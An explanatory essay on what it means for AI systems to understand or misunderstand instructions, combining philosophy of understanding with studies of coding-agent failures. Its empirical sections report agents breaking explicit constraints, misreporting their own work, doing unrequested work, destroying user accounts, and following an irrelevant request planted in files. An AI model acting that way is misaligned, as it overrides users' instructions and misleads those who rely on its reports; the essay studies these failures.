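# Misunderstanding in Artificial Agents and How Understanding Is Attributed to Them

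## What it means to ask whether a machine understands

Philosophy, cognitive science and artificial intelligence all address whether an artificial system can understand anything (a sentence, an instruction, a language, a field of knowledge), what such understanding would consist in, and how anyone could tell. The debate goes back to the early days of AI. It has become more practical since people began giving instructions in ordinary language to systems that write, search and act for them, because when such a system does the wrong thing, its user often says it misunderstood.

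A football supporter mentions "United" to ChatGPT, meaning Sheffield United, and complains that ChatGPT misunderstood when it answers about Manchester United. In Causal Map's *Yes, it's ok to say that an AI understands what you say* (2025), which gives this example, a pedant objects that ChatGPT is a set of matrices that predicts the next word, so it cannot understand or misunderstand. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the post replies that the pedant knew exactly what the supporter meant, and that people already use "understand" of humans and perhaps of dogs in overlapping ways that resemble each other without sharing one core. Causal Map's later post *Scare quotes, the Turing test, and memory* (2026) argues more narrowly that such remarks make sense inside a particular conversation and do not commit the speaker to the view that AIs understand just as humans do. Wittgenstein's readers disagree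 about this. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) cites Mollema's view that Wittgenstein's framework gives no support to psychological descriptions of language models.

The remark is natural, but what would make it literally true? To misunderstand an instruction is to assign it a meaning that differs from the intended one in a way that matters for what happens next. A website that sends every search for "United" to Manchester United's page gives the supporter the same wrong result, but few people would say that the website had assigned the word a meaning. Whether a chatbot is different depends partly on what a chatbot is and partly on what understanding is.

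### Language models and agents

A large language model is a neural network (layers of simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights) that its developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: a common tokeniser, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note, cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next,

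P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

and it writes by adding a likely token to the sequence and starting again. Each token enters as a generic list of numbers, and a mechanism called attention then revises those numbers, layer after layer, in the light of the surrounding text. Keller and Eisenmann's example is "bat", which may begin with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Presumably "United" works in much the same way. An earlier mention of Sheffield would push the numbers in one direction, and without it the model falls back on whichever club its training made likelier.

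The training has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over websites, books and code, often trillions of words in total. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers tune it on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. The claim that the model "just predicts the next word" leaves out this second stage. It also treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this pair of mistakes the redescription fallacy. Pointing out the fallacy does not show that ChatGPT understands anything, but the training objective alone will rarely settle whether it does, so someone has to study the trained model.

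An agent is a system that acts on instructions over several steps, for example by running commands or editing files. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent built on a language model as the model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code wrapped around the model. The harness composes the model's input, passes its output to tools such as a web browser, feeds the results back, keeps records, and repeats this loop without a person steering each step. If a chatbot wrongly takes "United" to mean Manchester United, the user loses a few seconds, but an agent with access to a credit card could act on the same mistake and buy two tickets to a match.

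### Naming the target and the system

The question "Does it understand?" is incomplete until someone specifies what the system is supposed to understand. The supporter's complaint is about one instruction. Understanding an instruction means grasping the speaker's meaning, which is what this person wanted on this occasion. The conventional meaning of the words may leave that open. Understanding a language is a much larger task, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A fluent English speaker who has never followed football may have no idea which club the supporter means. A tourist who knows ten words of English can still work out that a man pointing at a turnstile and saying "ticket" wants to see hers.

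*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) describes a concept as a set of rules that sorts objects. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules separate haikus from other poems, whereas Lincoln's birth in 1809 is a fact with no general rule behind it. Someone who understands what a haiku is should be able to define it, write one on any topic and pick one out from other poems.

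Philosophers have mostly studied the understanding of subject matters, such as quantum mechanics or the American Civil War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this kind of understanding with knowledge. A person can know that it is raining while knowing next to nothing else about rain, but to understand something is to see how its parts connect. The same entry touches only occasionally on concepts, languages and texts, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* places linguistic understanding, competence with words and their meanings, outside mainstream epistemology. Philosophers developed many current theories of understanding for subjects like physics, so it takes a further argument to apply them to a machine's understanding of a request about football.

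*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep these questions apart. It treats understanding as a relation, so every claim has the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is a target, and the claim can't be tested until both are specified. S is as hard to pin down as T, discussed above, because "the AI" can refer to several things at once. The paper distinguishes four levels, each with a human counterpart.

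| Level | What counts as the system | Question about a machine | Question about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | An architecture or technique, before anyone has built and trained a particular instance | Do language models of the usual design understand language? | Does the human species understand language? |
| Trained system | One particular model with its weights fixed | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do the graduates of a certain language school understand English? |
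| Embedded system | A trained model with tools, databases or human guidance to draw on | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it to reason in steps? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
| Distributed system | The model and its resources, or several models, taken as one unit | Does the pair of GPT-4 and its human prompter understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

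The last two levels, embedded and distributed, can involve the same equipment but differ in what the understanding is attributed to. At the embedded level it is attributed to the model, working with help, and at the distributed level to the whole system, which may understand something that no member understands alone.

Whether a machine understands can depend on the level being examined. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models that failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but played reasonably once researchers had added explicit reasoning and verification steps around the same trained network. The supporter's case is similar. If the chatbot keeps notes from earlier conversations, and one of them records a season ticket at Sheffield United, the model with its notes can get "United" right. Without the notes, the model has only the word itself, and a human stranger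 would do no better. In commercial products, even the boundaries between levels are hard to find, since what looks to the user like one model may pass each query to one of several. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the maker does not disclose the design, a researcher may have to make the claim about whatever level can be inspected.

### Constitution and evidence

Even with S and T fixed, two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it understands, usually because they have not separated what understanding is from what counts as evidence for it. A fever is evidence of influenza, but influenza is a viral infection, and a patient can have either without the other. AI researchers mostly measure understanding by a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Chen and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether the researchers take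 the score to be understanding itself or evidence of it.

Their worked example has two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observations, so many metres after one second, so many after two, and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²,

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, roughly 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. That makes 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two; doubling the time quadruples the distance. On a certain test LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs. EQUATION manages only 76%, because its formula describes an idealised fall without air resistance, and the objects in the test fell through air.

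Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark considers test performance at least part of what understanding is, and so chooses LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the score as only indirect evidence and chooses EQUATION because it contains the dependence of distance on time, which a table of observations captures implicitly at best. Neither scientist is wrong about the facts, and running the test again would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what understanding is. The suspicion behind Dr Decode's position, that a program may merely be retrieving answers, is familiar from John Searle's Chinese Room and Ned Block's conversing lookup machine.

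The distinction also helps in reading current work. Many researchers look inside AI systems for a world model, which is internal structure that mirrors the entities and relations of some domain and guides behaviour. *Beyond World Models* (2025) disputes that having such structure constitutes understanding, but does not claim that AI models lack the capacity to understand. A reader could accept the whole critique and still treat a world model as good evidence of understanding.

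### Two core accounts and two possible additions

Chen and colleagues group views of what understanding is into two core accounts. On the ability-based account, understanding consists of abilities such as predicting, solving problems, or answering questions about what would have happened under different conditions. The system's internal workings matter only because they produce those abilities. On the model-based account, understanding consists of having the right internal structure, such as representations or algorithms, and good performance is indirect evidence of that structure.

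A theorist may add further conditions to either account. Under the history requirement, the structure or ability must have the right causal connection to its target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has treated a patient called Alex but would have ended up in the same internal state had it treated a similar patient, Alex B. Anyone inclined to say that it understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history. Under the experience requirement, a system that understands must have certain conscious experiences. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not experienced love, not that she does not know the meaning of the word.

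Views that define understanding by both internal models and abilities are common. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires both an adequate internal model of the target and the ability to use it for reliable prediction.

Which program an ability-based view favours depends on which ability it counts, so Dr Benchmark's preference for LOOK-UP does not follow from the view itself. Given 1.5 seconds, a value that is not in the table, EQUATION returns about 11 metres and LOOK-UP has nothing to return. Someone who thinks the ability that matters is generalisation, correct performance on cases unlike those a system was trained on, will therefore agree with Dr Decode about the programs but disagree with him about what understanding is. History also complicates the comparison. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they tie the program directly to real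 objects falling through air, though Chen and colleagues would still hesitate to credit it with more than a narrow target, and would certainly not credit it with gravity. The experience requirement does not readily distinguish the two programs.

What counts as deeper understanding also depends on the account of understanding. If understanding depends on internal structure, a model that contains Newton's laws of motion has a deeper understanding than one that contains only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's follow from Newton's. If it depends on abilities, deeper understanding means better or broader performance. If it depends on history, a system that has received pictures of strawberries as well as sentences about them plausibly understands strawberries better than one that has received only the sentences. If it depends on experience, a person who has tasted a strawberry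 has an advantage over a person who has only read about them.

Chen and colleagues also advise narrowing S or T until the claim is no wider than the evidence. One wrong answer about "United" is evidence about a single chatbot, with whatever it could see of the conversation, and a single request. Whether right or wrong, one answer is very little evidence about whether language models understand English. There is even less evidence about agents. When van Duijn and colleagues tabulated the research in October 2026, they listed no studies of linguistic understanding in agents observed in interaction, so anyone who credits an agent with understanding its instructions is probably relying on tests of the bare model inside it.

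## Misunderstanding told apart from other failures

When an agent gets something wrong, the result alone rarely reveals whether it misread its instruction. Take a folder that holds three backups: Friday's copy of a customer database, Monday's copy of the same database, and the only remaining copy of a project that closed fourteen months ago. The user tells an agent to "delete the old backups". By "old" the user means superseded, and since Friday's copy has replaced Monday's, only Monday's should go. Seven agents might respond in seven ways:

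- One returns a parse error and deletes nothing.
- One takes "old" to mean more than a year old and deletes the closed project.
- One reads the instruction correctly but mistypes the path and deletes a file in another folder.
- One reads it correctly but lacks permission to delete anything.
- One reads it correctly and moves Monday's copy to another disk instead.
- One takes "old" to mean more than a year old, but works on a different server, where the only superseded backup is also the only one over a year old. It deletes the right file.
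- One deletes Monday's copy, exactly as told, but the user misspoke and meant to say "logs".

Ordinary speech might call almost any of these a misunderstanding. A useful definition has to be stricter.

### A definition with a threshold

Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, compares accounts from nine fields, among them linguistics, conversation analysis and communication engineering, and proposes a definition that covers people and machines alike. It turns the condition that the difference in meaning must matter into a threshold:

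d(M, M̂) ≥ τ,

where M is the intended meaning, M̂ the meaning the listener reconstructs, d a measure of the distance between them, and τ the threshold at which the distance becomes material.

Abbaschian doesn't specify d and τ, but they are easy to choose for a deletion. Let d be the number of files handled differently under the two readings. An agent following the superseded reading deletes Monday's copy and keeps the closed project, while one following the over-a-year reading does the reverse, so d = 2. If one such file is enough to count as a misunderstanding (τ = 1), the agent that deleted the closed project misunderstood. Another agent might take "old" to mean "replaced by a copy at least a day newer". That isn't quite what the user meant, but the agent would delete the same files in this folder, so d = 0.

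A divergence reaches the threshold for misunderstanding when it would change what the listener does, commits itself to or concludes. Where meanings fall into discrete categories, Abbaschian simplifies the criterion to M ≠ M̂, which is safe only if every difference between the categories matters. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* shows how much this assumption can affect the measured rate of misunderstanding. The 2025 study analysed conversations in which one person guides another around a map, each with a slightly different version, and recorded separately which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener settled on. Before any adjustment, the two landmarks differed in 7.07% of references. But when one map had an old mill and the other a mill wheel at the same spot, the pair usually agreed quickly that they were talking about the same place. Once the analysis allowed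 for such cases, the misunderstanding rate fell to 1.82%.

The definition comes with a model of how a divergence arises. The speaker encodes a meaning as a signal, such as a typed sentence, a channel carries the signal, and the listener reconstructs a meaning from whatever arrives. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, both ends work with a known code, so the listener can recover the message from a signal that arrives intact. A user and an agent can't rely on this, because the user's choice of words and the agent's interpretation each depend on background that the other cannot inspect. An agent can receive "Delete the old backups" exactly as typed and still misinterpret it.

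Mishearing, ambiguity, disagreement and deception are easy to confuse with misunderstanding. Mishearing is a failure of perception, and it leads to a misunderstanding only if it changes what the listener takes the speaker to mean. The equivalent for a text-based agent is receiving a damaged message. If the harness cuts off a long instruction before the words "except Monday's", the agent misunderstands its user even though it correctly reads the text it received.

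Ambiguity is a property of the message. "Old backups" has at least two readings no matter who receives it, and an agent that picks the intended one has not misunderstood it. Disagreement requires understanding. An agent that replies that Monday's copy should be kept has understood the request and rejected it.

Deception is harder to classify. A saboteur might assure the agent that the closed project exists elsewhere, hoping that the agent will delete the last copy. If the agent believes this, it has been deceived, but it has understood the words as the saboteur intended. Abbaschian therefore excludes deception, except where the listener misreads the deceptive intent. This exception is hard to apply because most successful lies depend on the listener missing that intent.

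A misunderstanding also differs from a misconception, which is an error in what the listener already believed. McRoy and Hirst (1995), in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference*, give the example of someone who thinks that Canada is one of the United States. Similarly, an agent might correctly understand an instruction to delete superseded backups, but keep Monday's because it wrongly believes that Friday's backup failed.

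### Why detection stays out of the definition

The formula applies whether or not anyone notices the divergence. Suppose the user stops the agent just before it deletes the closed project. If a misunderstanding had to go unnoticed, the agent's misreading would no longer count as a misunderstanding once the user spotted it, and nobody could truthfully say "I see you misunderstood me". Abbaschian avoids this problem by treating detection as a separate matter. The parties may never notice a misunderstanding, may notice it but fail to resolve it, or may notice and resolve it.

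Researchers know far more about misunderstandings that somebody caught, because unnoticed ones mostly leave no record. Large misunderstandings do not necessarily last longest. If an agent wrongly deleted forty files, somebody would probably notice the same day, but the loss of one archive might stay hidden until somebody needed it.

### Non-understanding

A parse error is a non-understanding, which researchers on dialogue systems distinguished from misunderstanding in the 1990s. Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, describe non-understanding as a failure to find one complete interpretation of an utterance. The listener may have found no interpretation, or several with no way to choose between them, and in both cases knows that something is wrong. A listener who misunderstands has found an interpretation, believes it is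 correct and carries on.

Danieli's *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes how this worked in DIALOGOS, a telephone system for Italian railway timetables. One caller spoke a broken sentence over a noisy line. The language-processing component could not interpret it and sent no representation of its meaning to the dialogue module, which selects the system's next reply, so the module apologised and asked again. Another caller wanted to go to Roma, but the speech recogniser output "Arona". This time the dialogue module received a well-formed destination, so it repeated "Arona" and asked where the journey would start, and only the caller could tell that something had gone wrong.

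The machine needed no insight into itself to notice the first failure, because a missing value triggered an apology. But it could not tell a wrong value from a right one. *Miscommunication and error handling*, a thesis chapter on spoken dialogue, explains more generally that misunderstanding resembles correct understanding because in both the listener settles on one interpretation and assumes it is right.

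Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, counted both kinds of error in RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms. Across 8,278 turns spoken by 46 people, the system found no interpretation for 17.0% and a wrong one for 13.5%. Both rates were much higher for non-native speakers of English (25.2% and 22.5%). They counted a turn as a misunderstanding if the system got even one concept wrong, whether or not the mistake affected the booking. The rate might be lower if misunderstandings were judged by their consequences, as Abbaschian proposes.

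Most of RoomLine's errors came from speech recognition, as when "Thursday morning" became "Friday morning". Others came from the limits of what the system could represent. Its grammar included "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation" but not "erase reservation", and it could not handle a request for a room on "Monday or Tuesday". Here inability and non-understanding are nearly the same, because the system could neither represent "or" nor act on it. In an agent built on a language model, one can more easily occur without the other. For example, an agent without permission to delete files can still interpret the word "delete" correctly.

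Language models also shift the balance of errors from non-understanding toward misunderstanding. A model computes next-token probabilities for any text it receives, so it has no built-in empty result to signal that interpretation has failed. Given a vague instruction, an agent may settle on one reading, and what would have been a harmless non-understanding in DIALOGOS may become a misunderstanding. The main exception is an agent that asks, "Superseded, or more than a year old?" It has not understood by Hirst and colleagues' definition, since it has two readings and has chosen neither, but the user would surely prefer it to an agent that guessed.

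### Right readings with wrong results

Three of the seven agents read the instruction correctly and still fail to do what the user asked. *Miscommunication and error handling* divides communication into four levels. The listener must attend to the speaker, perceive the signal, understand what the speaker is proposing, and accept the proposal. Each level requires the ones before it, but acceptance can fail even when the other three succeed. If one person suggests a film and the other declines because they have already seen it, they have still understood each other.

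The agent that moves Monday's copy to another disk fails at acceptance, not understanding, because it knew what the user wanted and did something else. It may have a good reason, perhaps a general caution about deleting things, and it may even be right.

The other two failures come after acceptance, the last of the four levels. The agent without permission understood and accepted the request but could not complete it. The agent that mistyped the path also understood the request but made an error in carrying it out.

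These verdicts are easy to reach because the example specifies what each agent took the instruction to mean. Someone looking at the folder afterwards would know much less. If the mistyped path had led to the closed project, the damage would have been identical to that caused by the over-a-year reading. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need evidence of what the agent was trying to delete, such as a written plan or its behaviour on a similar folder.

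### Lucky results and slips of the tongue

The agent on the other server has the wrong reading but deletes the right file. The same pair of readings gives d = 0 on that server's files and d = 2 in the original folder, and it is unclear which folder should count.

Abbaschian's wording gives some support to calling this a misunderstanding, because it includes what a listener *would* conclude or commit to as well as what it does. If the user wants the clean-up repeated every month, the agent has committed itself to a rule that will eventually delete the wrong file. If the agent reports that it removed "everything more than a year old", it has told the user about a policy they never asked for. For a single deletion with no report, though, the readings lead to the same result, and there is little reason to speak of a misunderstanding, although it does not follow that the agent understood the instruction.

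In the last case, the user says "backups" and means "logs". This is clearly a misunderstanding by the formula, since M concerns logs and M̂ concerns backups. It is also one by Hirst and colleagues' definition, because the agent has an interpretation that it takes to be right and that the user did not intend. McRoy and Hirst group misspeaking with failures to hear, as trouble that does not involve misunderstanding proper, but they are discussing slips that people correct in the same turn or the next one ("backups, sorry, logs"), before the two parties settle on different interpretations. Their grouping does not cover a user who never notices the slip.

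By the definition, this agent misunderstood. The definition assigns no blame, so a listener can misunderstand through no fault of its own. People are probably reluctant to say that the agent misunderstood because it sounds like blame, and the user would be more likely to say "I misspoke" than "you misunderstood me". Calling this a misunderstanding also assumes that the user's intention determines the correct reading. Anyone who thinks that the user's words determine it will say that the agent understood its instruction and that the instruction was a mistake.

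### The speaker's share of the fault

Speakers often contribute to misunderstandings, and misspeaking is an extreme case. Abbaschian identifies eleven mechanisms that produce, worsen or preserve misunderstandings, and several of them can begin with the speaker. The user may know exactly which backups to delete but describe them in words that also fit others, which Abbaschian calls encoding ambiguity. Or the user may assume that everyone in the company knows the rule about superseded copies, when the agent has never come across it. This mistake, called common-ground overestimation, is easy to make because people who know something find it hard to reason as if they did not.

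Another mechanism, intent underspecification, is a problem for the definition because the speaker has not yet formed a definite meaning. For example, the user may have forgotten that the closed project is in the folder and have no view about whether it counts as old. M then does not determine what should happen to the project, so the distance between M and M̂ is not well defined. If the agent deletes the file and the user objects, the objection may express a preference the user formed only on seeing the result. The agent did not obviously misread anything, although it may have been reckless to go ahead.

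*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logs from people working with coding agents, groups sessions by how the user behaves. "Vague requesters" leave tasks underspecified and delegate decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" redirect the work midway. To an observer, a change of mind can look much like the correction of a misreading. The most common type, however, is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal while correcting the details.

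An incomplete instruction need not lead to a misunderstanding if the agent can find the missing part elsewhere. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested this with 89 command-line tasks. They removed something essential from each instruction and put it somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a comment in a file, with an irrelevant request beside it. They counted only runs in which the agent came across the missing part, on tasks it could solve from the full instruction. Across the ten models, success rates in these runs ranged from 57% to 85%.

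GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten models at using the missing information, but it also carried out the irrelevant request in 73% of the runs in which it saw one, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The scores do not show whether GPT-5.5 misunderstood its users by taking the irrelevant request as part of what they wanted, or acted on it without connecting it to the user at all.

The experiment suggests a sensible way to divide the blame. If the backup folder contains a note saying that the company deletes superseded copies and keeps closed projects, the user's short instruction was good enough, and an agent that never opened the note is largely responsible for the result. If no such note exists and the agent had no chance to ask, the user bears more of the responsibility, though the agent misunderstood in both cases.

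### Misreadings in 20,574 coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how these failures occur in practice, using an unusually large dataset of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Developers worked with an agent inside a code editor in some sessions and at the command line in others. All of the records were public because developers had either published their chat histories or agreed to have their sessions logged.

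A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and listed the episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, with supporting quotations. It listed 29,896 episodes. A second pass removed almost half, often because the log lacked evidence of what the agent had done, leaving 16,118. Two human annotators checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled every episode with what went wrong and, where possible, why.

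Tang and colleagues call these episodes "misalignment". In AI safety, the word often suggests a system that knows what people want but works against it. Here it means any breakdown that the developer visibly corrected, so it covers malformed commands as well as deliberate disobedience.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
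| Gave an inaccurate account of its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| Did things nobody had asked for | 10.20% |
| Issued malformed commands or tool calls | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have more than one label. Roughly 4,300 episodes are labeled as misread intent, or about one for every five sessions.

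In a typical case, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The developer, who had evidently expected numbered pages or a "next" button, then asked how to get to the next page. Tang and colleagues observe that in most misreadings, the agent turns a loose request into something plausible that the developer did not want. They trace 44.10% of misreadings to underspecified requests, but the developers were not necessarily to blame for these, since an agent can ask or look for more information before it fills a gap.

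These figures count complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misunderstand. They miss cases where a developer quietly fixes the code or never notices the problem. The 26.95% is a share of visible breakdowns, not of all instructions. *SWE-chat*, which supplied 5,785 of the sessions, rated most of its sessions as largely successful. When its researchers inspected the 50 worst, the most common problems were users interrupting the agent before it could deliver anything and agents doing work unrelated to the request.

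When the same procedure is applied to the seven backup agents, the result depends heavily on what the user says afterwards. The last column gives the likely labels under Tang and colleagues' definitions.

| What the agent does | Kind of failure | Likely label in the coding study |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a parse error | Non-understanding | None that fits well |
| Deletes the closed project | Misunderstanding | Misread intent |
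| Mistypes the path | Execution error | Malformed command |
| Lacks permission | Inability | Probably none, since there is no behaviour to correct |
| Moves the file instead | Understood and did otherwise | Broken constraint |
| Deletes the right file from a wrong reading | Disputed | None, because the user has no complaint |
| Follows a slip of the tongue | Misunderstanding without fault, though disputed | None if the user admits the slip; misread intent if the user blames the agent |

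### Can the categories separate misreading from forgetting or overriding?

In principle, misunderstanding can be told apart from other failures. Tang and colleagues record causes separately from symptoms, and the causes include context loss, where the agent's work conflicts with something established earlier, and default-driven override, where the agent follows its usual habits instead of a stated preference. A misread request, a forgotten one and an overridden one should therefore be recorded under different causes.

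In practice the boundaries are less clear. Context loss covers two very different failures: forgetting an earlier decision and choosing not to consult it. The two specific causes are also rare, with context loss accounting for 4.30% of episodes and default-driven override for 2.44%. The most common cause by far, at 36.49%, is "instruction-following failure", which the annotators used when an agent did not follow a clear instruction and nothing more specific explained why. This label applies to 73.68% of the broken constraints. Tang and colleagues report that the logs directly support 94.18% of these attributions, but the logs are evidence only that the agent failed to comply with a clear instruction. Some of those agents may have misread the constraint, while others may have lost track of it or put something else first.

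Individual episodes raise similar doubts. One developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape", wanting an explanation. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, and the developer then explained that the whole presentation should be landscape. This is a clear misunderstanding of the type McRoy and Hirst study, in which the listener gets the words right but mistakes a question for a request. The episode has the label for misread intent, but the cause given is "scope overreach", which the annotation guide defines as knowing what the developer asked for and choosing to do more. That definition does not fit this episode, because the agent took the question for a request and so did not know what the developer had asked for.

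Another agent, helping with a login system, repeatedly changed settings in ways that destroyed user accounts or put them at risk. Tang and colleagues use this as their example of a broken explicit constraint, meaning one the developer stated literally. But they also say the agent should have *inferred* the constraint once the data loss became visible. Failing to infer what a developer wants looks more like misread intent, or carelessness, than disobedience.

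Human annotators also found the causes difficult to label. Two researchers who independently labelled 100 episodes chose the same causes only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for symptoms. GPT-5.4 matched their agreed labels in 72% of cases for causes and 84% for symptoms. The finding that about 27% of episodes involve misread intent is therefore more reliable than the finding that underspecified requests explain 44.10% of them. The annotation gives no cause for 26.85% of all episodes because none was evident from the log.

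*Wink* (2026) classifies coding failures from sessions that users marked with a "dislike". Unlike the previous classification, it uses a single category, "Did Not Follow Instructions", for both ignoring a constraint and missing the user's intent. That may be enough for a tool designed to get agents back on track, but it doesn't distinguish misunderstanding from disobedience.

In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) use finer categories. They gave coding agents tasks with explicit working rules, such as which files to leave alone or which tests to run first, and classified 20,726 failures to comply. They attribute 38.2% to rules that the agent did not perceive, 21.9% to rules that it gave a lower priority, 14.5% to partial compliance, 6.9% to interference from the software around the model, and 5.2% to limits of ability. If the labels do not overlap, that leaves about 13% for rules that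 the agent misunderstood. This is about half the share of misread intent in Tang and colleagues' study, as one might expect when the rules are explicit, though the two studies count different things.

Zhu and colleagues present these labels as hypotheses about behaviour, not as established causes. "Did not perceive" is an especially uncertain diagnosis for a language model. A log can show that an agent never mentioned a rule or acted on it. If the rule was in the model's input, however, the network processed it, and the log does not record what happened to that information afterwards.

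## What makes a wrong response an error about meaning

Someone who labels an agent's error "misread intent" assumes that the agent assigned a meaning to its instruction. People don't usually assume this about simpler machines. If a lamp warms the air around a thermostat's sensor, the thermostat will switch the heating off while the room is still cold. Its owner may call it useless but is unlikely to say that it misunderstood, because the warm air fully explains what it did.

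A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run, is a harder case because it works on a language. Suppose a programmer wants the average of two numbers and types a + b / 2. For 4 and 8, the program returns 8 instead of the expected 6. The compiler made no mistake, because in this language division comes before addition, whatever the programmer intended. Another compiler might wrongly treat 10 − 4 − 3 as 10 − (4 − 3), so that the program returns 9 instead of 3. That compiler gets the meaning of an expression wrong, but programmers call the fault a bug, not a misunderstanding.

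An error about meaning therefore takes more than an unwanted result, and apparently more than breaking the rules of a language. The buggy compiler has internal states that correspond to the code but none that correspond to what the programmer wanted. A comment reading "average of a and b" would not change what the compiler does, while a human reader would notice at once that the comment and the formula disagree. Both machines seem to lack a state that is about what somebody meant and that can be wrong about it.

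### A dispute about training

Participants in an online forum argued over whether this applies to AI training. One said that a system trained to do one thing that ends up doing another has failed to understand its developers. Another answered that the developers had specified the training objective badly, and that calling the result a misunderstanding was like saying that a computer misunderstands anyone who makes a syntax error. The reply was that a compiler is the wrong comparison, because people expect anything that understands ordinary language to work out what they meant when they typed something else, and they don't expect that of a compiler.

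As the objector pointed out, training starts from a network with random weights, which is in effect a random program, so nothing at that point could misread the objective. The procedure that adjusts the weights is an ordinary program throughout. Developers now build a network that handles language first and shape its behaviour afterwards, as a defender of the word "misunderstanding" noted, but it doesn't follow that the later training is a message to the network. The network does not read the rankings when developers adjust its weights in response to ranked answers. The comparison with a syntax error therefore seems fair for training, but much less fair for an instruction that a finished model receives as text.

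The distinction drawn in the exchange between lacking an AI that understands something and having one that misunderstands it matters beyond training. A stone, for example, neither understands nor misunderstands happiness.

### Whether misunderstanding presupposes understanding

The remark suggests an argument that only a system that already understands a good deal can misunderstand anything:

1. To misunderstand an instruction is to assign it a wrong reading.
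2. A reading has content, which means that it is about something, such as a football club.
3. A state can have content only against a background of other states that are largely correct.
4. A system with such a background already understands a good deal.

If the argument works, no one who denies that ChatGPT understands anything can consistently explain its blunders as misunderstandings. The pedant who says that it can neither understand nor misunderstand avoids this inconsistency.

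The premise about background comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. It is a form of holism, the view that what one belief is about depends on many others. In *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values*, Davidson imagines someone who sincerely says that pollux is a dread disease and castor is its cure. A listener who takes this at face value will also assume that the speaker believes in at least one dread disease and thinks that some diseases have cures. If the speaker then adds that pollux likes shade and flowers in June, the listener would sooner conclude that the speaker uses "disease" to mean some kind of plant than that the speaker holds astonishing views about illness. Davidson infers that anyone with a belief about disease, true or false, must have some true beliefs about what disease is.

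Each premise can be disputed. Against the first, someone could define a reading purely by behaviour, as whichever club's page a system returns for "United". A website with one fixed answer would then misunderstand the Sheffield supporter without understanding anything. People can use "misunderstand" this way, but then the compiler that followed the rules for a + b / 2 also misunderstood the programmer, and the word no longer separates errors about meaning from other wrong responses.

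A system's reading may have content only because people interpret its output, much as a map represents a coastline because people use it to navigate. Misunderstanding presupposes some understanding, which in that case could belong to the users and not to the machine.

The third premise is the most disputed. Davidson supports it by saying that without true views about disease there would be "no reason to suppose" that the person was thinking about disease. This concerns an interpreter's evidence, and showing that the thought itself depends on true background beliefs takes a further argument. Davidson's argument for this, based on the principle of charity in interpretation, is controversial. Some theories also hold that each mental state gets its content from its own function. If one of them is right, an animal could be wrong about an eagle while having almost no other beliefs about eagles.

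As for the fourth premise, a largely correct background may not amount to understanding. The LOOK-UP program was right about most falling objects, but Dr Decode would still deny that it understood how objects fall.

The conclusion is less paradoxical than it sounds, because what the system misunderstands is different from what it understands. A chatbot that takes "United" to mean Manchester United has misunderstood one request. If it has interpreted the request at all, then on Davidson's view it must have got enough right about football for its interpretation to be about a football club. A limited version of the argument therefore looks plausible to anyone who accepts some holism, though it leaves open how much the system has to get right.

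### A patient who is wrong about arthritis

A thought experiment in Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) suggests the answer may be less than one would expect. A patient has many ordinary true beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He then tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is specifically an inflammation of the joints, which is also how dictionaries define it. The patient is surprised, gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

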